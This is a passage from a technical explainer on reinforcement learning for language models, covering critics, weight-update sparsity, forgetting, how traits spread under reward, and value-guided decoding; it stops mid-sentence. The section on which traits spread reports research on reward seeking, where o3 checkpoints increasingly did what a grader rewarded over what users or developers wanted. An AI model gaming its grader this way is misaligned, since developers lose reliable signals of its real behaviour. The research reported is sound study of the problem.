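GRPO gives the same credit to every token in an answer. If the model reasons correctly for three steps and makes a mistake in the fourth, the correct steps get the same negative advantage as the mistake. PPO can separate them because it trains a value function, known as the critic, alongside the policy. The usual formula, generalised advantage estimation, compares the critic's predictions at successive tokens. Without discounting, it is

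$$\hat{A}_t = \sum_{k \ge 0} \lambda^k \delta_{t+k}, \qquad \delta_t = r_t + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

where $r_t$ is zero until the final token and the value after the end is zero. At $\lambda = 1$ the intermediate values cancel, and the advantage is the final reward minus $V(s_t)$. The critic is then only a baseline, so its errors add noise without changing the average gradient. At $\lambda = 0$ each token's advantage is the change in predicted value that it causes, plus any reward at that step. This is less noisy still, but now the critic's errors go straight into the gradient.

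The critic also has to be updated as the policy changes. If it lags behind an improving policy, its predictions are too low and ordinary answers look better than average. PPO therefore updates the critic on fresh answers throughout training, which requires running and storing a second large network. Developers normally discard the critic after training. They could save it and use it to guide decoding, but its predictions apply to the tuned policy, not the base model.

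GRPO omits the critic because training an accurate one takes a lot of compute and is difficult at this scale. In *Bringing Value Models Back*, Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested whether a larger critic would help. They froze the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model and trained critics of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to predict how well it would do on mathematics problems, using ten random seeds for each size. The critics' prediction error hardly changed with size but varied sharply between seeds.

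They suspect the critic's design is the cause. A conventional critic reads the unfinished answer and produces a number in one pass through a fixed stack of layers. In theory, some value functions require long sequential computation that such a network almost certainly can't do, however wide it is. The theorem covers specially constructed problems, so the scaling experiment is better evidence about real training.

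Shan and colleagues' alternative, GenAC, uses a generative critic, a language model that reasons in text about the partial solution and then scores it from 0 to 10. The critic's prompt includes the size and recent success rate of the model being trained, so the score can take into account which model is producing the solution. The researchers first trained the critic on reasoning written by GPT-5, then by reinforcement learning with a reward of $1 - (r - \hat{v})^2$, where $\hat{v}$ is the predicted value and $r$ the actual result. They then trained the policy and the critic together.

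Knowledge of the particular policy mattered more than general ability. Given the same prompt, GPT-5 had a mean squared error of 0.129, compared with 0.051 for the trained 8-billion-parameter critic. The trained critic was also better at ranking, picking the best of eight candidate continuations 33% of the time, compared with 20% for a conventional critic and 12.5% for a random guess.

These improvements only partly carried over to the policy. The table shows accuracy in per cent, averaged over 16 attempts per problem. RLOO resembles GRPO but compares each answer with the average of the others. VC-PPO is PPO with a pretrained conventional critic.

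| | AIME 2024 | AMC 2023 | MATH 500 | AIME 2025 | Average of six tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 26.5 | 69.7 | 87.2 | 22.9 | 50.2 |
| RLOO | 24.8 | 68.8 | 87.6 | 21.3 | 49.9 |
| VC-PPO | 25.8 | 70.8 | 87.5 | 21.7 | 50.4 |
| GenAC | 30.0 | 74.5 | 87.5 | 21.9 | 51.9 |

The conventional critic sped up early training but ended almost level with GRPO. GenAC finished 1.7 points ahead of GRPO on average, mostly because of two tests, and slightly behind it on AIME 2025. Each training iteration used about 2.1 times as many computing resources as with standard PPO, and the difference should be larger compared with GRPO, which has no critic. Shan and colleagues argue that faster learning per step makes up for this. They have shown that a better critic can produce a better policy, but not yet that it is the most efficient way to get one.

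### What changes in the weights

A single reinforcement-learning step appears to leave nearly all of a model's weights unchanged. *AuroraRL* (2026) reports that 1.12% of the weights in Qwen3-4B changed after an update, and about 1% in Qwen3-8B under each of three algorithms, including GRPO. The changed weights were scattered through every layer.

Much of this sparsity comes from rounding. Developers usually generate text with weights in BF16, a 16-bit number format that keeps only two or three significant digits. Rounding to this format erases changes smaller than about 1/256 of a weight's size, according to *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026). The AuroraRL experiments used a learning rate of one millionth, which is about how far common optimisers move a weight in one step. A weight of 0.02 would need about 80 steps in the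 same direction before its rounded value changed. The training software keeps a 32-bit copy of the weights, where these small changes accumulate. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) concludes that an update can change nearly every weight in this copy while about 99% of the BF16 weights stay the same.

The low learning rate is therefore the main reason why updates look sparser in reinforcement learning than in supervised fine-tuning, where the model learns to imitate example answers. In the GRPO experiments of *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity*, rates above about five millionths made training unstable, whereas supervised tuning normally uses higher ones. Rounding is only part of the explanation. SparseRL-Sync adopts a theory by Zhu and colleagues in which the pretrained weights also steer updates away from the directions that dominate each weight matrix. The theory's project page, *the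 path not taken*, says that supervised tuning instead targets the principal weights, and that methods designed to make it more efficient often work poorly for reinforcement learning as a result.

The pattern is similar over a whole training run. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) compares finished models with their base models and finds that reinforcement learning changed fewer weights than supervised tuning, with most of the changes in the middle layers. The updates of two separately trained models were nearly orthogonal at each layer, which the paper interprets as a sign that the models learned different shortcuts to the same skill. But unrelated directions in a space with millions of dimensions are almost always nearly orthogonal, so the result shows that the updates share no direction and is weaker evidence of what each model learned.

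An update can also be simple without being sparse. Any change to a weight matrix is a sum of patterns, each the product of one column and one row of numbers. In *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, Cai, Cao and colleagues (2026) kept only the largest pattern in each matrix's update and recovered more than 99% of the improvement in reasoning. This pattern also grew almost linearly during training. In tests on 13 models and 10 algorithms, Cai and colleagues extrapolated the final update from an early stretch of training, which made training up to 2.5 times as fast and kept over 96% of the reasoning performance. The largest pattern in the update need not be among the largest in the original weights, so this finding is compatible with the theory of Zhu and colleagues.

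### Forgetting

Training on one task can damage a model's performance on others. Reinforcement learning usually does less damage than supervised tuning, possibly because of how their gradients differ. Suppose the base model gives a token a probability of 0.1%. If the token appears in a demonstration, supervised tuning raises its logit with a gradient of 0.999. A policy gradient can reinforce the token only after the model samples it, which happens about once in a thousand tries, and only if the answer scores well. Reinforcement learning therefore mostly redistributes probability among outputs the model already produces.

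*Simple Recipe Works* (2026) reports that robot-control models forgot little when trained by reinforcement learning on one task after another, but forgot severely when supervised tuning was used instead. The paper relies on earlier work by Shenfeld and colleagues, who found that forgetting rises with the KL divergence between the base model and the tuned one. Divergence may not fully explain forgetting, however. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) tracks groups of attention heads in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct while the model learns to answer science questions. Supervised tuning learned the task faster but disrupted more of the existing circuits, and output divergence alone didn't fully predict what the model forgot.

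Supervised training can make a model worse at earlier tasks even when every demonstration is correct. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) analyses a simple classifier in which several tokens express the same right answer. Supervised training fits the demonstrator's choice among these tokens as well as the answer itself, and this extra fitting can shift the boundary between right and wrong answers on earlier tasks. A reward that accepts every correct wording adds no pressure to match the demonstrator's choice. The proof covers only one-token answers from a linear model, so it shows a possible mechanism but not how large the effect is in a large model.

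Reinforcement learning does not guarantee that a model keeps its earlier skills. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that the KL penalty in GRPO covers only prompts from the current task, so a model that stays close to its base on mathematics problems may still drift on poetry. The paper proves that the divergence on an old task's own text limits how much reward the model can lose on that task. To control that divergence directly, a developer needs some of the old prompts and a copy of the old model. Without them, the penalty protects earlier skills only where the new prompts are similar to the old ones.

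### Which traits spread

A reward changes more than the behaviour it measures, because a policy gradient reinforces whole answers with everything in them. Soubki and colleagues describe this with the Price equation from evolutionary biology. Let $s$ be a score for some trait of an answer, such as its length or its agreement with the user, and let $\omega$ be the answer's probability after a training step divided by its probability before. The average level $T$ of the trait then changes by

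$$\Delta T = \mathrm{Cov}(\omega, s)$$

Suppose a model is equally likely to give any of four answers, two correct and two wrong, and an update multiplies the probability of each correct answer by 1.1 and each wrong answer by 0.9. If both correct answers and one wrong answer are long, the probability of a long answer rises from 75% to 77.5%, even though length is not part of the reward.

Soubki and colleagues tested the equation by training a small Qwen model on multiple-choice arithmetic. The prompts included a suggested answer, and the reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. When the suggestions were right at least half the time in training, the model followed almost every wrong suggestion in later tests. When they were right 25% of the time or less, they had almost no effect. The sum of the covariances matched the measured change to within 0.033. Copying a suggestion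 that is often right earns reward, so this is a learned shortcut more than a trait that merely accompanies good answers. In a separate simulation, a trait with no effect on the reward still spread when it was more common among good answers.

The Price equation can explain a change only after the fact, because it needs the model from both before and after the step. The *Beam Model Technical Report* attempts to forecast the change from how common a behaviour is before reinforcement learning and how far its rewards exceed those of the alternatives. If a behaviour's log-odds increase at a constant rate, it takes about twice as long to reach 50% from 0.01% as from 1%. Using only measurements from before training, the Beam team predicted whether a misbehaviour would become more or less common under different reward functions.

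*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and co-authors from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a more general framework called Trait Selection Decomposition, which measures the separate training pressures that make a trait more or less common. Its most important prediction is that, at a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as working out what the grader rewards and doing that. These strategies can gain in every environment, while a trick that works in only one gains only when that environment comes up. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar hypothesis with a toy model, in which enough variety lets reward-seeking dominate even if it starts out very rare.

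Evidence from real models is mixed. Apollo Research and OpenAI took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a reinforcement-learning run and taught each that its grader rewarded one thing while its users or developers wanted another. Later versions were more likely to do what the grader rewarded. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the same test on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after its reinforcement learning, and found no such effect.

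## How is a value function for text learned?

Developers train a value function on unfinished answers, each paired with a target number. The simplest target is the reward of the finished answer. Later methods use other targets to reduce noise or to learn from old text, and some also collect new training text that resembles what the guided model writes. The value function is usually a pretrained language model, often a small one, with a new final layer that outputs a single number.

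### Predicting the final reward

The basic recipe comes from FUDGE, Yang and Klein's prefix classifier. In the version that Mudgal and colleagues call CD-FUDGE, the base model answers each training prompt and a reward model scores the answer. Every prefix of the answer gets that score as its target, and training minimises the squared error:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[ \frac{1}{2} \sum_t \big( V_\theta(x, y_{\le t}) - r(x,y) \big)^2 \right]$$

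An answer of 200 tokens therefore gives 200 training examples with the same target. Each target is noisy. If the base model succeeds from some prefix 30% of the time, the targets for that prefix are zeros and ones, never 0.3. Squared error still leads to the right value, because for any prefix $s$

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(V_\theta(s) - r)^2 \mid s\right] = \big(V_\theta(s) - \mathbb{E}[r \mid s]\big)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(r \mid s)$$

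The variance of the reward doesn't depend on the network, so the best prediction is the average reward. Mudgal and colleagues prove that, under regularity conditions, gradient descent on the noisy targets converges to a stationary point of the loss computed with the true values.

The proof assumes that the base model wrote the training answers, but the original FUDGE learned from an existing labelled dataset. A network trained on other writers' text learns how answers turn out when those writers finish them. For example, if experts wrote the solutions to a set of mathematics problems, the network will overrate a difficult opening that experts can complete but the base model can't.

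### Bootstrapping

CD-Q, the other recipe from Mudgal and colleagues, doesn't wait for the end of the answer. Its target for an unfinished prefix is the average of the network's own values one token later:

$$v(s) = \sum_a \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)\, V_\theta(s + a)$$

Only a finished answer gets the actual reward as its target. The target for unfinished text comes from the network's own value estimates for possible continuations. Reinforcement learning researchers call this bootstrapping. In the earlier example, if the values for "open" and "closed" were correct, the target for "The museum is" would be 0.35. The training software treats the target as a constant, although it comes from the network being trained.

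CD-Q's training target averages over the base model's possible next tokens no matter who wrote the prefix, so CD-Q can learn from existing text once a reward model has scored it. The developer still needs the base model's probabilities at every prefix. The average also covers the whole vocabulary, which takes a lot of compute if the network can score only one prefix at a time.

Nearly all one-step targets start out as arbitrary numbers. At first only the target at the end of an answer is correct, and that information spreads back one token at a time. Brown and colleagues reject one-step targets in their method for this reason.

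A compromise is TD(λ), which blends the network's predictions at later prefixes with the final reward. If $N$ tokens remain, the target is

$$G_t = (1-\lambda) \sum_{n=1}^{N-1} \lambda^{n-1}\, V_\theta(s_{t+n}) + \lambda^{N-1}\, r(x,y)$$

At $\lambda = 1$ this is the CD-FUDGE target, and at $\lambda = 0$ it is the predicted value one token later. Han and colleagues' Value Augmented Sampling used $\lambda = 0.95$ for summaries and dialogue. At that setting, the actual reward has a weight of 63% when ten tokens remain but only 8% when 50 remain. In the dialogue experiment, $\lambda = 0.95$ gave a better trade-off between reward and divergence than $\lambda = 1$ with the same procedure.

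TD(λ) avoids the sum over the vocabulary because it uses only prefixes that occur in the answer. Again, the base model has to write the answers. Han and colleagues sampled them at a temperature of 0.7, which makes likely tokens even more likely, so, strictly speaking, they learned values for this sharpened version of the base model.

### Learning from logged text

Sometimes a developer can train only on a fixed collection of text with rewards, such as old conversations. Ordinary Q-learning works badly in this case because its target uses the highest Q-value among all possible next tokens, and many of those tokens never follow the current prefix in the data. The network's values for those tokens are guesses, and taking the maximum picks out the guesses that are too high.

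Implicit Language Q-Learning, or ILQL, avoids this by training a Q-function and a value function together. Verma, Tec and colleagues (2026), in *Bilevel Optimization of Synthetic Trajectories for Multi-Turn LLM Fine-Tuning*, give its loss, which without discounting is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\big(r + V_\theta(s') - Q_\theta(s,a)\big)^2\right] + \mathbb{E}\left[L_\tau\big(Q_\theta(s,a) - V_\theta(s)\big)\right]$$

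where $s'$ is the next state in the log. The expectile loss $L_\tau(u)$ equals $\tau u^2$ when $u$ is positive and $(1-\tau) u^2$ when it is negative. With $\tau = 0.5$, the best $V$ is the ordinary average of the Q-values. A higher $\tau$ penalises underestimates more than overestimates, which moves $V$ towards the best token in the data.

Suppose the log continues "The museum is" with "open" 75% of the time and "closed" 25% of the time, with Q-values of 0.2 and 0.8 as before. The average Q-value is 0.35 and the maximum is 0.8. With $\tau = 0.9$, the expectile is 0.65, and tokens outside the log don't affect it.

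The value estimate is optimistic only about the choice of token. The first term uses squared error because, in a conversation, $s'$ includes the user's reply, which the model doesn't control. Squared error averages over good and bad replies, so one lucky reply doesn't make a poor question look like a good one.

Han and colleagues point out that ILQL aims for the policy with the highest reward, however far that policy is from the base model. Its values may therefore be too high when a prefix has good endings but the guided model rarely writes them. When they adapted ILQL to learn from newly generated answers, it did worse than Value Augmented Sampling.

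An offline method also depends on what the log contains. Verma and colleagues fill gaps in the log with synthetic conversations, many of them poor, and train a small network to weight each conversation by how much it helps on real validation tasks. This weighting did better than treating all the data equally. In their main setting, the reward is −1 for every turn until the task is complete, so the value of a conversation is minus the expected number of turns left.

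### When guidance changes the text

More accurate value estimates generally make guided answers better. Han and colleagues trained value networks on datasets of three sizes and tested each network on half-finished answers, taking the correct value of each answer to be the average reward of ten completions.

| Training examples | Validation error (mean squared) | Reward of guided answers |
|---|---|---|
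| 32,000 | 0.852 | 0.287 |
| 64,000 | 0.811 | 0.355 |
| 96,000 | 0.676 | 0.411 |

Error fell and reward rose with each increase in data, though not in proportion. From the first row to the second, error fell 5% and reward rose 24%. Three runs are too few to establish a general rule. Even a perfect value function would have some error here, because the average of ten completions is noisy.

More seriously, a network with low validation error can still be inaccurate during guided decoding, because the test prefixes came from the base model, whereas guided decoding uses prefixes that the network helped to choose. Suppose the base model opens one answer in 10,000 with a certain phrase. A training set of 10,000 answers would contain the phrase about once, so the network's value for it would be little better than a guess. If that value is too high, guidance may select the phrase in half of all answers.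 The network is then least reliable on prefixes that the guided model often produces, and stronger guidance makes the mismatch with the training data worse.

Q♯, the method of Zhou and colleagues, addresses this by collecting prefixes from the guided model. In the first round there is no value network yet, so the base model writes everything. Each later round works as follows:

1. Pick a random position in the answer.
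2. Let the guided model write up to that position.
3. Let the base model write the rest, and score the finished answer.
4. Store every prefix from the switch onwards with the final reward.
5. Retrain the value network on the data from all rounds.

The base model finishes the answer because the soft values of the best policy depend only on the base model's completions. The guided model affects which prefixes the value network is trained on, but not their correct values, so data from earlier rounds remains valid. PPO's critic, by contrast, estimates the values of the current policy, so its targets change as the policy does.

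Q♯ learns the distribution of rewards instead of the soft value itself. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, the network predicts the probability of success $\hat{p}$, with the cross-entropy loss

$$-r \log \hat{p} - (1-r) \log(1-\hat{p})$$

The software then computes the soft value from the prediction:

$$V(s) = \beta \log\left( \hat{p}\, e^{1/\beta} + 1 - \hat{p} \right)$$

For graded rewards, the network predicts the probability that the reward falls in each of several ranges, and the software averages $e^{r/\beta}$ over them. Since $\beta$ enters only at this stage, a developer can change the guidance strength without retraining. Training the network to predict $e^{r/\beta}$ directly would be awkward because, with $\beta = 0.1$, the targets would be 1 for a failure and about 22,000 for a success.

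Soft values remain sensitive to small errors when success is rare. With $\beta = 0.1$, a success probability of zero gives a soft value of 0, while one of 0.1% gives 0.31. Telling these apart takes thousands of completions. Zhou and colleagues prove that Q♯ converges to the best policy if the network can represent the true reward distribution. However, the main term of their error bound can grow with $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$, where $p$ is the base model's success probability. This factor is 1 when the base model succeeds half the time and about 10 when it succeeds 1% of the time.

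In their mathematics experiments, Zhou and colleagues collected 16 answers per question and discarded questions where all 16 were right or all were wrong. This removes examples that don't help separate good steps from bad ones, but it biases the predictions. If the base model solves a kind of question 5% of the time, 44% of the groups of 16 answers contain no correct answer and are discarded. The average success rate in the remaining groups is about 9%.

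They also tested their design choices by changing one at a time. The table shows accuracy in per cent on validation problems from GSM8K (school arithmetic) and MATH (competition mathematics).

| Version of Q♯ | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| One round | 82.3 | 67.4 |
| One round, only the first prefix after the switch | 80.5 | 64.5 |
| One round, squared error | 81.4 | 65.4 |
| One round, whole-vocabulary network | 81.4 | 66.4 |
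| Two rounds | 83.5 | 68.5 |

Training on every prefix after the switch helped most, even though prefixes from the same answer are far from independent. The second round added just over one point on each test. This is weak evidence that the round fixed the shifted-data problem, because it also added new answers to the old ones, and no comparison run added the same amount of text from the base model alone. The differences are also small. The GSM8K validation set has about 750 problems, so one point is seven or eight problems.

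In *Evolutionary Guided Decoding*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) address the same problem with Iterative Value Refinement, which they ran for two rounds. In the first round, the base model writes four answers per prompt, and the value network learns to predict their rewards by squared error. In the second, the guided model writes complete answers with $\beta = 0.5$, and the network learns from those. Liu and colleagues argue, without proof, that the new text covers more of what the best policy would write.

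Both the prefixes and the targets change here, because the guided model also finishes the answers. In the earlier tree example, a second round like this corrects the preference for the safe left branch.

However, the correction goes too far. With $\beta = 0.1$, the second-round value of the right branch is 0.999, but its soft value is 0.70, because reaching the rare ending incurs a KL penalty of about 0.30. The targets in Iterative Value Refinement omit this penalty. With perfectly learned values, the second round would give the right branch odds of about 8,000 to 1, whereas the best policy gives it odds of about 405 to 1.

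The guided model's answers can contain more successes to learn from than the base model's. Q♯ has to estimate how often the base model succeeds, which is difficult when it almost never does. Iterative Value Refinement can gradually steer the model towards successful answers, provided the first round finds some.

### Values from an aligned model

*Transfer Q* (Chakraborty, Ghosal and colleagues, 2024) estimates values with a preference-trained model, such as an open model already tuned with DPO, instead of a value network. At each step, this model proposes ten candidate tokens and completes the answer after each one. A reward model scores each completion, and that score is the candidate's value estimate.

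The estimates reflect how a well-trained model would finish the answer, so they should be closer to the best policy's values than the base model's averages are. They also take a lot of computation, about 50,000 tokens of trial completions to write a 100-token answer. The method also uses the aligned model's token probabilities in place of the base model's, so it steers a model that alignment has already changed.

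The available model may have had training on a different reward, $r_{\text{BL}}$. Chakraborty and colleagues then weight each completion by how much more probable it would be under the best policy for the target reward $r$. If both policies use the same base model and the same $\beta$, the closed form for the best policy gives

$$w(x,y) \propto e^{(r(x,y) - r_{\text{BL}}(x,y))/\beta}$$

With $\beta = 0.5$, a completion whose target reward is one point above its original reward counts about 7.4 times as much as one with equal rewards. When the two rewards differ greatly, a few completions dominate the average and make the estimate very noisy, especially since the algorithm draws only one completion per candidate.

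The completions are necessary because the reward model was trained on finished answers. ARGS, an earlier method that Liu and colleagues use as a baseline, skips the completions and applies the reward model directly to the unfinished text. This scores the prefix as if the answer ended there, and that score can differ greatly from the prefix's value. For example, a reward that checks the final number in a mathematics solution gives zero to both a correct half-finished solution and a hopeless one, because neither contains a final number. The reward therefore can't guide the choice between them.

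A learned reward model gives fragments more varied scores, but those scores aren't reliable either. Its training data contained no comparisons between unfinished answers, and it may give a good opening a low score for being incomplete or a high score to text that sounds complete too early. In one example from Chakraborty and colleagues, a user asked for JavaScript code to convert 31 to binary, and ARGS produced a repetitive list of conversion exercises. They chose the example to show their own method's advantage, so it doesn't show how often such failures happen.

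### One prefix or the whole vocabulary?

A value network can score candidate tokens in two ways. A single-prefix network takes the answer so far with one candidate appended and outputs one number. A whole-vocabulary network takes only the answer so far and outputs a value for every possible next token, much as a language model outputs logits.

The whole-vocabulary design takes less compute to run because one pass gives the value of every possible next token. A single-prefix network would need a separate evaluation for each one, so in practice developers score only the most likely candidates. Zhou and colleagues found that scoring the base model's top 20 tokens worked about as well as scoring the full vocabulary. They evaluated all 20 in one pass by changing the attention mask, which controls what each token can attend to, so that each candidate could attend to the answer but not to the other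 candidates.

Scoring each candidate separately takes more computation than scoring the whole vocabulary at once. Han and colleagues estimate that each new token requires one step of the base model plus one step of the value network per candidate. If computation is proportional to the number of parameters, an 8-billion-parameter base model and a 1-billion-parameter value network with 20 candidates use 28 units of computation per token. With a whole-vocabulary network of the same size, the total would be 9. Processing the candidates in parallel should make the difference in waiting time smaller than the difference in computation.

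Single-prefix networks still gave better results in both studies. In the Q♯ ablation, they scored 0.9 points higher on GSM8K and 1.0 points higher on MATH. Zhou and colleagues suspect this is because the single-prefix network has fewer parameters and does more computation for each candidate.

Han and colleagues investigated the cause more closely, using a whole-vocabulary network with 32,000 outputs. Each output has its own weights in the final layer, and the weights for a rare token get hardly any training, so the token's predicted value can be almost arbitrary. A single-prefix network takes the candidate token as part of its input text and uses the same final weights for every token.

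Their experiments support this explanation. Bootstrapping from the exact average over the vocabulary worked much worse than bootstrapping from sampled tokens, even though it should be less noisy. This was apparently because the average included the bad values for rare tokens. Restricting guidance to likely tokens helped a lot. The number of candidate tokens made little difference up to about 2,000, but results got worse beyond that.

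They then tried a dueling network, which predicts one value for the prefix and a separate advantage for each token. The advantages start at zero, so a token whose advantage is rarely updated in training keeps the value of the prefix. This worked much better than the plain design, and training the two parts with separate objectives worked better still. Neither version performed as well as the single-prefix network.

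### Learning values inside the model's weights

Some value-based methods fit a Q-function that is part of the language model. They use the same kinds of targets and squared-error losses as the methods above, but they retrain the model, so there is no separate component to remove.

KL-regularised Q-learning writes the Q-function as $\beta$ times the log-ratio of the model's token probability to the base model's, plus a value $V_\theta(s)$ from a small extra layer. The model equals the base model at the start of training, so every log-ratio is zero and all tokens after a given prefix have the same Q-value. The probabilities then change only as the model learns differences in value between tokens. An ordinary Q-network with a randomly initialised final layer would start with arbitrary preferences among tokens.

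Brown and colleagues fit this Q-function to a blend of predictions and rewards like the one in TD(λ). The one-step error in the blend is

$$\delta_t = r_t + V_\theta(s_{t+1}) - Q_\theta(s_t, a_t)$$

In general, computing the value of the next state requires averaging the Q-function over all possible tokens and subtracting a KL penalty. With this form of the Q-function, the log-ratios in the average cancel the penalty exactly, leaving only $V_\theta(s_{t+1})$. Like PPO, the method still needs new answers from the current model in every round.

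Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Trajectory Bellman Residual Minimization*, dispense with the extra layer too. Adding the same constant to all of a model's logits leaves its probabilities unchanged, so a language model has one unused number at every position. Yuan and colleagues use it to represent the value:

$$V_\theta(s) = \beta \log \sum_a e^{\mathrm{logit}_\theta(s,a)}$$

The classical method would compute an error at each token and square each one separately. Yuan and colleagues add up the errors over the whole answer and square the total. The values at intermediate positions cancel, and apart from a constant factor the loss for one answer is

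$$\left( \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + V_\theta(x) - r(x,y) \right)^2$$

In the earlier two-answer example, where the best policy's scaled log-ratios were 0.37 and −0.23, a prompt value of 0.43 makes the loss zero for both answers.

Training needs only one answer per prompt and no critic or clipping. The answers can come from any model, and Yuan and colleagues prove that training converges to a policy close to the best one if the network can represent the solution. But the sum also removes information about individual tokens. The gradient gives the log-probability of every token in the answer the same weight, so a correct step before a mistake gets no separate credit, as in GRPO.

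*Bellman-Consistent Trajectory RL for LLM Arithmetic Reasoning* (2026) builds on this method and credits the whole-answer error with avoiding the double-sampling problem. When the next state is random, the gradient of a squared error is biased unless the developer draws two independent next states from the same position. But for ordinary text the next state is certain, so a second draw would be identical and the problem doesn't arise even with token-level errors. It could arise when a tool or a user adds text partway through.

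Hong, Dragan and Levine (2024), in *Q-SFT*, replace squared error with a loss that resembles ordinary supervised training. They argue that regression on moving targets becomes unstable in large networks, and that a new value layer wastes what the pretrained model's probabilities already contain. Their method learns from logged data and requires total rewards between 0 and 1. For a logged token $a$, it minimises

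$$-w \log p_\theta(a \mid s) - \sum_{a' \neq a} \frac{1-w}{|\mathcal{A}|-1} \log p_\theta(a' \mid s)$$

where $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the size of the vocabulary. The weight $w$ is an estimate of the token's Q-value, which without discounting is

$$w = r + \max_{a'} \frac{p_{\bar\theta}(a' \mid s')}{\pi_{\text{data}}(a' \mid s')}$$

Here $p_{\bar\theta}$ is a slowly updated copy of the network and $\pi_{\text{data}}$ is the policy that produced the log. If $w = 1$ for every token, the loss is ordinary imitation. A lower weight moves part of a token's probability to the rest of the vocabulary. If a token follows a prefix 40% of the time in the log and has a Q-value of 0.5, the network learns a probability of about 0.2. Dividing 0.2 by 0.4 recovers the Q-value, which is why the formula for $w$ contains that division.

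The network's probabilities therefore represent values, and sampling from them directly would still partly imitate the logged data. Hong and colleagues also fine-tune a second model to imitate the data, and combine the two models when generating text. Q-SFT is a partial exception among these methods because, although its values are in a separate network, that network is a full language model.

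## How does a learned value steer generation?

A decoding procedure uses a value function's predictions to choose text. The simplest procedure adjusts the probability of each next token. Others generate several continuations and choose among them, or delete tokens and regenerate them. The procedure affects both how much computation an answer takes and how much an inaccurate value function can harm it.

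### Reweighting each token

Controlled decoding multiplies the base model's probability for each token by $e^{Q/\beta}$. When an implementation considers only the $k$ most probable tokens, each step works as follows:

1. The base model computes the probabilities of the next token.
2. The software keeps the $k$ most probable tokens and drops the rest.
3. The value network scores the answer with each of these candidates appended.
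4. The software multiplies each candidate's probability by $e^{Q/\beta}$ and rescales the results so that they add up to one.
5. It draws a token, appends it to the answer and starts again.

Here is one step with $k = 3$ and $\beta = 0.25$:

| Candidate | Base probability | $Q$ | $e^{Q/\beta}$ | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 50% | 0.2 | 2.2 | 11% |
| Second | 30% | 0.6 | 11.0 | 33% |
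| Third | 15% | 0.9 | 36.6 | 55% |

A fourth token with a base probability of 2% and a value of 1.0 would have received about 10% of the new probability, but the cutoff at $k = 3$ prevents the model from ever choosing it. The best policy never rules out a token that the base model might write, so the cutoff changes the target slightly, though it also excludes rare tokens, whose learned values are the least reliable.

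The same reweighting can help or hurt, depending on where the values come from. *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* compares several sources on the untuned Qwen3-1.7B. It steers every token and grades the answers with a separate reward model. On 100 general instructions, the average grade was 1.81 without steering and 5.53 with a trained value network. The average was −2.94 with Transfer Q*, which scores trial completions, and −9.57 with ARGS, which applies a reward model directly to the unfinished text. On 100 harmful requests, all three methods improved the grade, but the trained network improved it far more.

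### Steering only at uncertain tokens

Many tokens are nearly certain before any steering. The method in *Sparse Junction Steering*, called SIA, leaves these alone and consults the value network only when the base model is uncertain. It measures uncertainty by the entropy of the next token:

$$H(s) = -\sum_a \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s) \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)$$

SIA reweights the candidates when the entropy of the next-token distribution exceeds a threshold and otherwise draws from the base model. If one token has a probability of 99% and another has the remaining 1%, the entropy is 0.06. If four tokens are equally likely, it is 1.39.

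The researchers also tried steering at random positions, at the start of the answer, at sudden jumps in entropy, and at positions chosen from the model's attention pattern. Steering wherever entropy was high worked best at nearly every share of tokens steered, from few to most. Steering only the start of an answer was competitive on harmful requests but did worse on general instructions. The best entropy threshold was about 1.0 for most models and tasks, although the share of tokens above it varied. Models were more uncertain when answering harmful requests, so the same threshold led to more steering.

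Most models scored highest with 20% to 80% of tokens steered. Steering about 20% usually matched best-of-8 with roughly a quarter of the computation. Combining SIA with best-of-K took a third to a sixth as many passes through the language model for the same quality. The main evaluation used a reward model from the same series as the one that supplied the training scores, so the two may share some biases. A check with GPT-4o on selected settings showed the same relative trends.

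Steering fewer tokens gives better answers, which suggests that the learned values contain errors. With exact soft values, steering every token would produce the best policy, and skipping tokens could only lower the penalised reward. *Sparse Junction Steering* attributes the improvement partly to noise in the values, and finds that sparse steering tolerates stronger guidance than full steering does. Entropy is an imperfect guide to which tokens to steer, because a model can assign high probability to a token that leads to a bad answer.

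### Choosing among answers and blocks

Best-of-K needs no value function, since it scores only finished answers. It also moves the output away from the base model by a predictable amount. Suppose no two answers have the same reward, and let $u$ be the share of the base model's answers that score below a given answer. Best-of-K makes that answer $K u^{K-1}$ times as probable, because any of the $K$ draws may produce it and the other $K-1$ must all score lower. Averaging the log of this factor over the selected answers gives

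$$\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi_{\text{best-of-}K} \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\right) \le \log K - \frac{K-1}{K}$$

The limit is 1.39 − 0.75 = 0.64 nats for $K = 4$ and 3.91 − 0.98 = 2.93 nats for $K = 50$. The divergence can be lower because a model may write the same answer more than once. If it always writes the same answer, the divergence is zero for any $K$.

Large values of $K$ require a lot of compute, and the user has to wait for complete answers. Mudgal and colleagues therefore apply the same idea to blocks. The base model writes $K$ continuations of $M$ tokens each, the value network scores them, and the software keeps the best one and repeats the process from there. The user can read the first block after $M$ tokens.

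Selecting block by block also makes better use of the samples. Suppose an answer has four blocks and each turns out well 25% of the time, independently of the others. Only one complete answer in 256 has four good blocks, so best-of-8 finds one about 3% of the time. Choosing among eight candidates for each block succeeds about 66% of the time if the value network always scores a good block highest when there is one. Mudgal and colleagues report that blockwise selection with a $K$ up to ten times smaller reached the same reward as best-of-K.

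The divergence can be larger because each block adds its own share. For an answer of $L$ tokens, the bound becomes

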